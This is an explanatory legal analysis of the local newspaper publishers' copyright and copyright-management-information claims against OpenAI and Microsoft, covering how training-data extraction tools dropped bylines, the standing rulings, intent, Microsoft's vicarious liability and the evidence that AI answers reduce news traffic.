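The claim that OpenAI removed the newspapers' copyright management information will probably survive a motion to dismiss but will be hard to win. OpenAI acknowledges that its software may have left out some bylines and notices when it prepared web pages for training. It denies that it did so on purpose or had reason to think this would help or hide copyright infringement. Thirty of the 35 publishers have no other claim, and the law provides damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation.

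The most immediate threat to the claim eased on 4 December 2026, when the federal appeals court in New York revived a similar suit by Raw Story and AlterNet that a Manhattan judge had dismissed in 2024.

### What the publishers have to prove

To win under section 1202(b)(1), the publishers must show that:

- they conveyed CMI with their articles;
- OpenAI intentionally removed or altered it;
- neither the publishers nor the law authorized the removal;
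- OpenAI knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement.

The publishers should have little trouble showing that they conveyed copyright management information (CMI). The legal definition is broad enough to include links to a copyright notice or terms of use, and nearly every newspaper web page has several kinds of CMI. Richner Communications and the other publishers also say that none of them gave OpenAI permission to use their work.

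The harder parts of the claim concern OpenAI's state of mind. The publishers must prove that OpenAI intended to remove the information and had some awareness of what the removal would lead to, which courts call a "double scienter" requirement. The publishers describe the law as a ban on "knowing" removal, but the statute says "intentionally", and OpenAI's defence depends partly on the difference.

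The 30 publishers with only this claim cannot sue for infringement because they are not suing over registered copyrights, but they still have to connect the removal to an infringement. They can do so because a publisher can own a copyright without registering it, even though registration is required to sue for infringement. The infringement can also be OpenAI's own, since the federal appeals court in New York held in *Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020) that the law is not limited to infringement by third parties or in the future.

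### How the software separates an article from its byline

OpenAI disclosed in its 2019 paper on GPT-2 that it had extracted text from web pages with two free programs, Dragnet and Newspaper. Dragnet divides a page into blocks and identifies the main text using features such as the number of words and links in each block. Its creators wrote in 2013 that they aimed to separate the main content from navigation, advertising, "copyright notices and the like".

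The Newspaper tool also extracts the body of an article, but it can return the title and author separately if the user asks for them. The publishers believe OpenAI did not ask for them.

The publishers illustrate their claim with "Valley Stream North seniors learn life lessons", a story in the *Long Island Herald*. Its web page shows a title and byline, as well as a copyright notice and the site's terms. On the publishers' account, OpenAI would have processed a page like this in four steps:

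1. A crawler downloads the page.
2. Dragnet or Newspaper identifies the paragraphs about the high school seniors.
3. OpenAI saves those paragraphs and leaves out the title, byline, notice and terms.
4. The model trains on the saved paragraphs.

If the reporter's or newspaper's name appears within the paragraphs, it stays in. The amount of CMI removed would therefore vary from page to page, and the publishers might need to examine individual articles to prove each violation.

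#### Does the example show what OpenAI did?

The *Long Island Herald* is a poor example because the publishers have no evidence that its articles were in WebText, the dataset OpenAI made with Dragnet and Newspaper. Their consultant lists no text from Richner Communications in OpenWebText, the public recreation of WebText. The *Herald* articles that the publishers found without CMI were in C4, which Google's researchers made from the Common Crawl web archive.

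Google's researchers built C4 without Dragnet or Newspaper, using plain text that Common Crawl had already extracted. They removed every line that did not end in a punctuation mark, a rule that would delete the headline "Valley Stream North seniors learn life lessons" and most bylines. Another rule removed lines containing the words "terms of use". Google's method would therefore account for the titles and bylines missing from C4, whatever OpenAI did with its own copy of the archive.

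The publishers nevertheless write that "it follows from these examples" that OpenAI removed their CMI. They also argue that OpenAI must have kept using the same extraction software for later models because it never announced a change. But they complain that OpenAI stopped disclosing how it built its datasets, so its silence about the software is weak evidence that nothing changed.

This gap is most serious for the 13 publishers, including The Ogden Newspapers, that have only the CMI claim and no text listed in OpenWebText. Their case depends on how OpenAI processed Common Crawl.

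OpenAI has since supplied some of the missing evidence. In its September motion against the news plaintiffs, OpenAI describes running scripts on the raw code of web pages to find usable language. It says some alleged CMI may have been left behind because it was not useful for training, and for the purposes of the motion it does not contest that this happened. The local publishers could cite that description, though OpenAI could still contest the point at trial.

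The sample of WebText that OpenAI published may also help the local publishers, who could search it for their own articles. Stein noted in his December 2025 order that Ziff Davis had alleged finding "hundreds of full copies" of its articles' body text there, without copyright management information (CMI).

### Did the removal harm anyone?

A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A violation of a statute is not enough. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court said the injury must closely resemble a harm that American courts have traditionally recognized. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court held that people whose files the bureau had never sent to anyone lacked standing to seek damages, because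 an error in an undisclosed file had not hurt them.

OpenAI's training data looks a little like those undisclosed files. If a program removes a byline from a copy that no reader sees, it is unclear what the newspaper has lost.

#### Judge McMahon's answer

Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in November 2024 that Raw Story and AlterNet had suffered no harm a court could recognize. Their evidence was similar to the local publishers'. According to Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024), the two outlets relied on "approximations" of OpenAI's training sets in which their articles appeared without copyright management information (CMI).

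The sites wanted damages for the removal, and an injunction because ChatGPT might later reproduce their articles without credit, as Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) explains. McMahon ruled that they lacked standing to seek either. In her view, their real grievance was that OpenAI had used their articles without paying, a harm that section 1202(b)(1) does not address. She also thought ChatGPT was unlikely to repeat one of their articles, given how much other text it was trained on.

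This was the first time a court had dismissed a CMI claim for lack of standing, according to Sookman's *Copyright management information insights from Raw Story v OpenAI* (2024). McMahon left open the possibility of an amended complaint but said she was "skeptical" that the sites could describe a suitable injury (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Copyright Suit By 2 News Websites, For Now*). She rejected their proposed amendment in April 2025 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Big News*).

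#### Judge Rakoff's and Judge Stein's answer

Judge Jed Rakoff reached the opposite conclusion in The Intercept's case in February 2025. He reasoned that the DMCA "adds another stick to the bundle of property rights" that authors already had under copyright law, and that removing CMI injures that property. Because the law also requires a link to infringement, he considered the injury close to the one in an ordinary copyright suit. Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. Open AI, Inc* (2025) calls it "the same property-based harm".

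Judge Sidney Stein agreed two months later in the cases brought by *The New York Times*, the *Daily News* group and the Center for Investigative Reporting. He wrote in the Southern District of New York's *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) that the credit bureau case was different because the traditional harm most like a false credit file is defamation, which requires someone to publish the false statement. Copyright infringement doesn't require publication, since a person can infringe by making a copy that nobody else sees.

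OpenAI also argued that any lost subscriptions or licensing fees came from the copying, not the missing bylines. Stein replied that the removal helped hide the infringement, which could make users more willing to rely on ChatGPT and less likely to subscribe to a newspaper. The possibility that the newspapers would have suffered the same losses if OpenAI had kept the CMI did not affect their standing.

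Stein's comparison with copyright is persuasive, but McMahon identified a weakness in the newspapers' case. The publishers will struggle to name a loss that the removal alone caused, because they would have nearly the same complaint about lost readers and unpaid licences if OpenAI had copied every article with its byline and copyright notice intact.

#### The appeals court's ruling

Stein took over Raw Story's case and in June 2025 declined to reconsider McMahon's dismissal, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In re OpenAI Inc Copyright Infringement Litigation Raw Story Media*. The sites appealed. At the appeal hearing on 18 March 2026, a judge expressed surprise that OpenAI's lawyer could not say whether its system had duplicated the sites' articles, as Keller reported in *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* (2026).

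On 4 December the appeals court ruled 2 to 1 that the sites had plausibly alleged a real injury. It set aside the judgment for OpenAI and sent the case back to the trial court, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law (Faisal, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, 2026). The sites can now revise their complaint, according to Libnanews' *Droit d'auteur* (2026).

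The appeals court's ruling binds the Manhattan court, so McMahon's decision no longer threatens the 30 publishers as it did when they sued. They would still have to describe a comparable injury, and so far they say little more than that they "rely on CMI information to protect their copyright interests". They could add detail about lost licensing or readers who did not learn where an answer came from. OpenAI can ask the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to review the appeals court's ruling.

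The federal appeals court in California had already found standing that September in a similar case, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026). The court accepted that programmers who accused AI coding tools of reproducing their code without attribution had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, though the programmers lost for a different reason.

### Which versions of the claim have survived?

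Stein's April 2025 opinion is the best guide to how he would rule on a motion to dismiss the local publishers' claim. He let the *Daily News* group and the Center for Investigative Reporting pursue the same claim against OpenAI but dismissed the one brought by *The New York Times*.

*The New York Times* had argued that because ChatGPT's answers repeated its articles without CMI, OpenAI must have removed the CMI during training. Stein pointed out that the answers were only excerpts, so a complete article in the training data could have kept its byline even if ChatGPT reproduced three paragraphs from the middle. The newspaper had not explained how the removal took place, and its assertion that OpenAI's process removed CMI "by design" was too general.

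The other two plaintiffs described Dragnet and Newspaper, with the Center for Investigative Reporting giving the most detail. It alleged that OpenAI used both programs to create a backup, that OpenAI left out authors and titles when using Newspaper so the results would match Dragnet's, and that its skilled engineers must have known what the programs did. Stein found this enough for an early stage of the case, when courts in New York are lenient about allegations of intent.

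Stein dismissed the *New York Times* claim but left the newspaper free to refile it, and OpenAI's September motion responds to a new version. In December 2025 he let Ziff Davis's claim proceed, largely by referring to his April opinion.

The local publishers make almost the same allegations about the software as the Center for Investigative Reporting did, so their claim will probably survive too. Stein also dismissed the removal claims against Microsoft in April 2025, because the plaintiffs hadn't described anything Microsoft did to remove CMI. The publishers avoided that problem by bringing their CMI claim only against OpenAI.

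#### Removal from ChatGPT's answers

The publishers also allege that OpenAI removes copyright management information when ChatGPT fetches pages to answer a question and when its models generate text. These two allegations are weaker than the one about training data.

The ruling in *Doe v. GitHub* shows the problem with the allegation about generated text. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Codex and GitHub's Copilot (a different product from Microsoft's chatbot), two tools that write computer code. A trial judge dismissed their CMI claims in 2024 because the programmers had not plausibly alleged that the tools produced identical copies of their code (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub*, 2024). The programmers asked the appeals court to decide whether copies had to be identical.

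The appeals court upheld the dismissal because it found that the tools had not "removed" CMI. According to the summary by court staff, the tools created new works that had never contained CMI, rather than taking it off a copy of an existing work. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the decision in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), which describes the suit as an attempt to stretch a narrow law into a new source of liability.

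If a New York court followed that reasoning, the lack of a byline in an answer that ChatGPT writes from its trained parameters would not be enough to violate section 1202(b)(1). The publishers also weaken their claim by saying that OpenAI's products fail to preserve CMI "by design", the same phrase that did not persuade Stein when *The New York Times* used it.

But *Doe v. GitHub* does not settle the claim over training data. The programmers argued on appeal that the defendants had removed CMI from the code used for training, but the court refused to consider this because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, they had not given sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue that theory. The local publishers' claim centres on the same theory. The ruling also does not bind a New York judge, because it comes from an appeals court in California.

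A rule requiring identical copies would also do little to weaken the publishers' claim about training data. OpenAI's software allegedly saved the full text of each article and left out the information around it. Stein used a similar test in April 2025 for the separate claim about distributing works without CMI, asking whether the copies were "close to identical". The excerpts in the *New York Times* and *Daily News* complaints failed that test, but a complete article body would be much more likely to pass.

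Retrieval falls between training and generation, because ChatGPT starts with an existing web page that contains copyright management information (CMI). However, its answers usually link to their sources, and the legal definition of CMI includes links to identifying information. OpenAI argued in the Ziff Davis case that such links count, but Stein did not need to decide the point. The local publishers have not offered an example of a ChatGPT Search answer without a link.

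### Did OpenAI intend to remove the information?

The news plaintiffs' claims have reached summary judgment, where the plaintiffs need evidence to support their allegations. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026) but has not ruled.

OpenAI says it wanted to extract readable text from computer code. The raw file behind a web page contains thousands of lines that no reader sees, and a model trained on them would tend to produce more of the same. By its account, OpenAI's programs kept the useful block of text and did not search the rest of the page for bylines and copyright notices to delete, so the loss of CMI was a side effect.

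OpenAI adds that someone can know about a side effect without intending it. In 1995 Congress considered a bill that would have banned "knowingly" removing CMI, but the law it later passed uses "intentionally". The same sentence of the law uses "know" for the link between removal and infringement, which suggests that Congress distinguished between the two words deliberately.

The most dangerous precedent for the publishers is *McGucken v. Shutterstock* (2026), from the federal appeals court in New York. Shutterstock, an image platform, had removed the hidden data, including any CMI, from every picture that users uploaded. The court upheld summary judgment for Shutterstock because the evidence showed that it removed the data mainly to avoid computer viruses and the spread of personal information, "not for any reason related to infringement". OpenAI also relies on *Beaulier v. Meta* (August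 2026), in which a California judge held that keeping the useful parts of a page and discarding the rest does not show intent. The judge let the artist who had sued revise the complaint, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*, which appears to cover the same case.

The publishers have three useful replies:

- Dragnet's creators named copyright notices as one of the things it was meant to exclude. OpenAI chose the program when that description was public.
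- Newspaper could have saved authors and titles. If OpenAI turned down that option, the omission was a choice and not a technical necessity.
- Shutterstock's reasons had nothing to do with copying the pictures. OpenAI removed the surrounding information as part of preparing the copies that the publishers say infringe.

OpenAI's explanation also fits some kinds of CMI better than others. Menus and code would be bad training text, but a headline is ordinary English and often summarizes the article well. OpenAI would need to explain why it discarded headlines too, or show that in many cases it kept them.

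The publishers have undermined their own argument, though, by saying that OpenAI left out authors and titles because Dragnet usually did not extract them and OpenAI wanted consistent data. A jury could believe that account and still conclude that OpenAI had no interest in hiding anything, since wanting consistent data is an innocent reason. The publishers also mention that the Newspaper software advertises a way of "avoiding IP blocks", but this concerns how a crawler gets a page, not what the software removes from it.

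To prove intent, the publishers will probably need internal OpenAI documents, such as an engineer's message about what to do with copyright notices. If the news plaintiffs have found such a document in discovery, it could help every newspaper. Without one, the evidence mostly shows that OpenAI knew the information would disappear. That might be enough for a court that treats a nearly certain result as intended, but *McGucken* makes this less likely.

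### Did the removal help or hide infringement?

The newspapers argue that the removal is connected to infringement in two ways. Extracting clean text made it easier to train models on copied articles, they say, and the removal concealed the source of articles that ChatGPT later repeated.

On the second theory, the local publishers argue that if OpenAI had kept the CMI, its models would have learned to associate it with the articles and would have been more likely to include it in their output. They add that users who saw a copyright notice might have hesitated to use the text, and the newspapers might have discovered the copying sooner.

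In reply, OpenAI's motion says that the news plaintiffs' experts ran no experiments to test this theory and cited no study showing that a model trained with copyright management information (CMI) would attach the right CMI to a repeated passage. One could train two small models on the same articles, one with bylines and notices and one without, and compare their outputs. Until someone does, the theory is plausible but speculative. A model that repeats a passage from the middle of an article might well leave out a byline that appeared only at the top.

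OpenAI also says that the news plaintiffs' experts already had the articles they got its models to repeat, and used the titles, authors' names or text in their prompts. It argues that the source of an answer cannot be hidden from someone who used that source to write the prompt. Its expert concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 alleged repetitions in the ChatGPT logs. Even if this is right, it is only indirect evidence of what OpenAI had reason to expect when it removed the CMI, which is the legal question.

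OpenAI promises to cover certain business customers' costs if someone sues them over ChatGPT's output. The publishers take this as proof that OpenAI expected infringement, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI expected when it built WebText. OpenAI announced the promise in late 2023, more than four years after it released GPT-2, and companies often insure customers against lawsuits they hope to win.

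The public datasets do not fit the concealment theory especially well either. C4 keeps each page's web address next to its text, which is how the publishers' consultant could count tokens for each newspaper's website. If OpenAI's own datasets did the same, it kept a record of every article's source. Removing a byline could still violate the law, because the statute forbids removing "any" CMI, but OpenAI would have a stronger argument that it was not trying to hide its copying.

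### Would fair use end the claim?

A ruling that training is fair use would defeat most of the CMI claim. Fair use is not infringement, so software that only helped OpenAI make fair use of an article would not have facilitated infringement. A California judge accepted this argument in *Kadrey v. Meta* in June 2025, reasoning that Congress would not have excused a fair user from liability for infringement and then held them liable for removing "some boilerplate". Stein does not have to follow that decision, but it fits the statute's wording.

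The outcome could be more complicated if he treats training and ChatGPT's answers differently:

| Ruling on fair use | What would be left of the claim over training data |
|---|---|
| Training is fair use, and the answers do not infringe | Nothing, if Stein follows *Kadrey* |
| Training is fair use, but some answers infringe | The theory that the removal concealed the source of those answers |
| Training is not fair use | Both theories, but the publishers would still have to prove OpenAI's state of mind |

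The middle outcome would leave the local publishers with their weakest evidence, since they have no examples of ChatGPT repeating their articles. They could also argue that a fair use ruling about *The New York Times* does not cover a small-town weekly. But then the 30 publishers without an infringement claim would have to pay to litigate fair use anyway.

The publishers could lose the CMI claim even if the court entirely rejects OpenAI's fair use defense. OpenAI could argue that the law was unsettled when it built its datasets, so it had no reasonable grounds to know that training on news articles would infringe. The direct infringement claim does not require such grounds, so the five registration publishers could win on infringement while all 35 lose on CMI.

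## Can Microsoft be held liable for OpenAI's training?

Microsoft could be liable for OpenAI's training if it had the power to stop the copying and profited directly from it. The publishers have good evidence that Microsoft supplied computers and money, but little evidence that it had any control over which text OpenAI used. Only the five registration publishers make claims against Microsoft, and they argue that it is liable on three grounds.

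| Theory | What Microsoft allegedly did | What the publishers still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Joint direct infringement | Helped build the training datasets, then stored and processed them and the finished models on its supercomputer | Proof that Microsoft made the copies and did not just own the machine |
| Direct infringement through Copilot | Gave users copies or close versions of articles | An example involving one of their articles |
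| Vicarious infringement | Controlled OpenAI's copying and profited from it | Proof of control over the training text and of a direct benefit |

### What Microsoft supplied

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and about $12 billion more later. It also built and ran a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use on Azure, its cloud computing service. Richner Communications and the other publishers say the machine had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. That put it among the five most powerful publicly known systems in the world.

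Microsoft announced the machine in May 2020. That month, OpenAI said in its GPT-3 paper that it had trained the model on a cluster that Microsoft provided. If the newspapers' articles were in GPT-3's training data, they very likely passed through Microsoft's computers.

The link to Microsoft is weaker for WebText, the dataset used to train GPT-2. OpenAI described WebText in February 2019, months before Microsoft invested, so the partnership is not evidence that Microsoft helped build it. However, OpenAI later used an expanded version to train GPT-3.

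### Did Microsoft make the copies itself?

In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York held that a direct infringer is someone whose own deliberate act causes the copy. The cable company Cablevision let customers record programs on its servers. The court decided that the customers who pressed "record" made the copies, even though Cablevision owned and maintained the equipment. Microsoft can argue that OpenAI likewise made the training copies, because OpenAI's engineers chose the datasets and started the training.

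The publishers reply that Microsoft was "intimately involved in every step", including building the datasets, but they plead this only on information and belief. They also quote Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, whose statement suggests a smaller role. He said in 2023 that Microsoft builds the infrastructure while OpenAI's people are "innovating on the algorithms and the training". The *Cartoon Network* court left open whether a party could contribute so much to a copy made by someone else that direct liability would be fair. The publishers probably need that exception, or internal documents showing that Microsoft worked on the datasets.

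The publishers may have a better argument that they have not made. Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026), filed against the book authors in the consolidated OpenAI litigation, acknowledges that Microsoft gave OpenAI portions of the Bing index at OpenAI's request. The index is the store of web text behind Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft's own crawlers collected that text, so the company cannot say that someone else made those copies.

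The authors' expert claims to have found 8 of their works in an earlier portion of the index and 24 in a later one. Microsoft calls these findings inconclusive. Newspaper articles are ordinary web pages and should appear in a web index far more often than books. The local publishers do not mention the transfer in their complaint, and they would have to find registered articles in the portions that Microsoft shared.

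Microsoft also keeps its own copies of OpenAI's models. If a model that has memorized an article is legally a copy of that article, Microsoft copies the article again each time it installs the model on a server. This theory does not require Microsoft to have acted jointly with OpenAI, but nobody has shown that the models memorized the registration publishers' articles.

### Copilot's answers

Microsoft runs Copilot, so the publishers can hold it responsible for the chatbot's answers without proving anything about how OpenAI trained its models. Their main obstacle is that they have no example of Copilot reproducing one of their articles, whereas the *Daily News* group showed it returning an entire *Chicago Tribune* article in 2024.

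Microsoft says such copying is rare. The authors' expert searched 8.2 million Copilot conversations and found 24 responses that matched 30 words of a book, or about three per million. That is weak evidence about news, because Copilot fetches web pages to answer questions about current events and has much less need to fetch a novel.

Microsoft argues that the news plaintiffs had "every ability to opt out of web grounding", according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026). OpenAI makes a similar point about retrieval.

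### Did Microsoft control OpenAI's copying?

Vicarious infringement requires the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it. The publishers also say Microsoft knew where the text came from or was "willfully blind", but knowledge would matter more to a contributory claim, which they do not bring.

In *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H.L. Green*, the case about bootleg records, the appeals court compared two groups of earlier decisions. Courts had held dance hall owners liable when a band played songs without permission and the owner profited from the crowd, but they had not held landlords liable for infringement by their tenants if the landlords charged a fixed rent and did not supervise them. The court thought the store chain, which took 10 or 12 percent of the record sales, was more like the dance hall owners.

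Microsoft resembles the landlord in that it can run a supercomputer without reading the text that passes through it. OpenAI's engineers can load a dataset and start a training run while Microsoft keeps the machines working. But OpenAI was this computer's only user, and the publishers say Microsoft designed it for training on essentially the entire public internet. Microsoft could hardly have picked out a *Concord Monitor* article among hundreds of billions of tokens, but it might have been able to refuse to process any scraped text.

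Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI determine whether it had the right to refuse. The companies signed three main agreements, in 2019, 2021 and 2023, according to the Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), but the public version redacts many of the terms. A right to inspect or veto training data would be strong evidence of control, but the publishers do not cite any contract term that grants one.

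The publishers say that OpenAI reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 "at Microsoft's behest". That suggests Microsoft had influence, but OpenAI's board had removed Altman without Microsoft's consent, and influence over the choice of chief executive would not give Microsoft authority over OpenAI's datasets.

This element can be hard to prove. A California judge recently dismissed a vicarious claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it, as Densen and Gordils (2026) explain in *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation*. The plaintiffs had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from obtaining or using infringing material. The judge contrasted this with a case in which the defendant had centralized control and could block users. Microsoft is closer to that defendant than NVIDIA was, because it operated the computers throughout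 the training.

### Did Microsoft profit directly from it?

The publishers point to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, its cloud revenue and its own AI products. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, so a 27 percent stake just before that round was worth about $197 billion on paper, or 15 times what Microsoft had put in.

But an investor's gain may not be direct enough. In *Softel v. Dragon Medical* (1997), a man was president of an infringing company and owned shares in it. The New York appeals court found this evidence "too attenuated" to show a direct financial interest in the infringement. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is much larger, but the value of that stake also depends on many things unrelated to newspaper articles.

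The more than $75 billion in annual Azure cloud revenue that the publishers cite is weaker evidence because it comes from all of Azure's customers. A fee for computing time also does not depend on whether the training text is licensed. The appeals court in *Cox* rejected vicarious liability for a similar reason, since subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they pirated music.

The publishers' best argument concerns Microsoft's products. Microsoft says it partnered with OpenAI partly to get technology that would improve its software and hardware. It also sells OpenAI's models to other businesses. It began offering GPT-6 Astra two days before filing its September motions, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*.

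Even so, the publishers have to connect that income to the infringement, usually by showing that infringing material attracts customers. The NVIDIA plaintiffs failed to show that The Pile, a dataset they said contained their books, was such a "draw". Similarly, the judge in a music company's suit against Meta accepted the company's allegations of control but not of a direct financial interest, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026).

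Probably few people bought Copilot because its model was trained on the *Daily Hampshire Gazette*. The publishers could answer that customers are drawn by the whole body of copied text, without which there would be no product to sell. In *Arista Records v. Usenet.com* (2009), a Manhattan judge interpreted this element in copyright owners' favor, holding that infringement need only be one of the things that attract customers, not the main one. But that case involved a service people used to get pirated music, while Copilot's customers mostly pay for help with other work.

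### Why the complaint gives two figures for Microsoft's stake

The 49 percent figure early in the complaint is left over from the older profit-sharing terms, and the 27 percent figure later on is Microsoft's stake since OpenAI's restructuring.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced that its non-profit parent had become the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial business had become OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The publishers call Microsoft the biggest shareholder, but they quote OpenAI's statement that the Foundation still controls the company. That statement makes it harder to infer from Microsoft's shares that Microsoft controls OpenAI.

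The older terms may help the publishers. They entitled Microsoft to 75 percent of OpenAI Global's profits until it had recovered its investment, which looks more like the store chain's cut of record sales than an ordinary shareholding does. The court would have to look at the terms in force when each alleged infringement occurred, so it could reach different conclusions about GPT-3 and GPT-5.5. The terms changed again in April 2026, when the companies dropped revenue-share payments and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology became non-exclusive, according to PPC Land.

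### Why there are ten OpenAI defendants

The law treats each company in a group as a separate person. Outsiders usually cannot tell which one ran the crawler, holds the datasets or employs the engineers, so plaintiffs tend to name them all. Richner Communications and the other publishers describe the OpenAI companies this way:

| Company | Role |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | Non-profit founded in 2015, which controlled the rest of the group until October 2025 |
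| OpenAI LP | For-profit company formed in 2019 |
| OpenAI GP, LLC | Manages OpenAI LP |
| OpenAI, LLC | Formed in 2020; sells ChatGPT and access for software developers |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Manages and directs OpenAI, LLC |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Formed in December 2022; Microsoft held a minority stake |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC and OAI Corporation, LLC | Holding companies between OpenAI, Inc. and OpenAI Global |
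| OpenAI Foundation | The non-profit's name since October 2025 |
| OpenAI Group PBC | The commercial business since October 2025 |

The publishers say OpenAI Global was directly involved in designing and developing the GPT products, but it was formed two and a half years after GPT-3 came out and shortly after ChatGPT's launch. It could have taken part only in copying and development done after it was formed.

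The publishers also claim that the parent companies are vicariously liable for what their subsidiaries did. Ownership alone does not make a parent liable. In *Banff v. Limited* (1994), a case about a copied sweater, a Manhattan judge required a connection between the parent and the infringing acts. The publishers should meet that test more easily for OpenAI, Inc., which they say ran the group, than for Microsoft.

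### What Microsoft has told the court, and what the court has decided

Microsoft filed separate summary judgment briefs against the authors and the newspapers on 4 September 2026, and recommended that Judge Sidney Stein read the one against the authors first. In that brief, Microsoft says that OpenAI had the researchers and could gather the text but lacked computing power. Microsoft says it provided the money and machines, and knew how to turn new technology into products.

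In its brief, Microsoft uses this division of labour to contest one kind of direct infringement claim. The authors accuse OpenAI of downloading pirated books from the website LibGen, and Microsoft says it had no part in acquiring them. It could say much the same about the newspaper articles that OpenAI scraped, but not about text from the Bing index.

In its brief, Microsoft answers the authors' vicarious liability claim only by arguing that training is fair use, in which case OpenAI's training would not be infringement and Microsoft could not be liable for it. It does not argue that it lacked control or a direct financial benefit. It also describes the sharing of the Bing index as a step in training, which fair use would also cover. That may help its fair use defense, but it makes Microsoft look less like a company that merely rented out computers.

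The Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs have asked Stein to rule that Microsoft is vicariously liable as a matter of law. The argument takes up less than a page of their brief. If he agreed, his reasoning about control would help the local publishers, because both cases involve the same contracts and computers. The publishers would still have to show that Microsoft benefited from the copying of news articles.

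No ruling on Microsoft's vicarious liability has been reported in the lead cases. Stein let the direct infringement claims go forward in April 2025, according to Loeb & Loeb, but he did not decide whether Microsoft had copied anything. He has also dismissed the claims against Microsoft over copyright management information and over contributory infringement by users. He may never need to decide how much control Microsoft had over training, because the vicarious claim over training fails if he finds that training is fair use. The dispute with Microsoft would then mostly concern Copilot's answers.

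## What harm do the publishers allege, and what do AI companies pay for news?

The publishers say they have lost readers, advertisers, licence fees and staff because of OpenAI and Microsoft, but they do not quantify any of these losses. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that AI answers can reduce visits to websites, but the strongest evidence concerns Google's AI summaries, and Google is not a defendant. The publishers' complaint that nobody paid them is more convincing. AI companies pay some large news organizations tens of millions of dollars a year, and there is no published evidence that any of the 35 publishers received an offer.

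### The four harms in the complaint

Richner Communications and the other publishers live on advertising, subscriptions and licensing. When readers get their articles some other way without paying, they say, four things happen:

1. The publishers lose subscriptions and licence fees.
2. Fewer people see the advertisements in their papers and on their websites.
3. Advertisers and potential licensees have less reason to sign agreements.
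4. The newspapers find it harder to attract and keep journalists.

Any loss of subscriptions and advertising would depend mostly on what chatbots tell their users. A chatbot's answer explaining a zoning dispute might take a reader away from the *Concord Monitor*, but training a model on the paper's story about it would not. The publishers have no example of such an answer. They could still lose licence fees, because a publisher could charge for the use of its stories in training even if the chatbot never repeated a word of them.

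The complaint gives no before-and-after numbers for any plaintiff. WEHCO Newspapers, for example, reports 67,609 paid subscribers and more than 2.3 million monthly online users, but not how many it had before ChatGPT. The clearest sign of shrinkage is at Community Impact Newspaper in Texas, which has 37 outlets, down from 40 earlier in the period the suit covers. The publishers do not blame AI for the drop. They also do not name any advertiser that left, licensing deal that fell through or reporter who quit.

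They could have included such details without discovery, since newspapers keep their own subscription and traffic records. Other publishers have given figures when suing AI companies, according to the trade publication Press Gazette. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, told a court that its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third since the end of 2024, and blamed Google. The Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* accused the AI search company Perplexity of taking 119,467 articles and sought 16,500 yen (about $110) for each.

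### Google's summaries have reduced visits

Google introduced AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, in May 2024. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that they cut search traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 5 percent. It compares those articles with the same articles in German and French as Google rolled out the feature, which helps rule out other causes, such as a subject going out of fashion. This is good evidence of the effect on Wikipedia, but the effect on news may differ, because people often visit Wikipedia to look up a single fact, which a summary can easily supply.

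For news and other media companies, the evidence is less rigorous. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade group for large online publishers, covering eight weeks in mid-2025. The typical member got 10 percent fewer visits from Google than a year earlier, and twice as many members reported declines as gains. Microsoft Advertising also used the group's research in *Holiday ROI opportunities* (2025), which told publishers that some of them were losing up to 25 percent of their search traffic to AI summaries.

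The local publishers could quote that to show that Microsoft knew AI answers can keep readers away from websites, but it would not show that Copilot or ChatGPT had done so.

### The effect of ChatGPT is harder to measure

ChatGPT sends people to other websites much less often than Google does. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Users clicked through to another website in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. About three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in those ten months. Websites that depend on advertising, as many newspapers do, received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's.

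Part of that gap exists because people use ChatGPT for tasks, such as drafting a cover letter, that would not have led them to a newspaper anyway. The more important question for the publishers is whether ChatGPT replaces searches that used to bring them readers.

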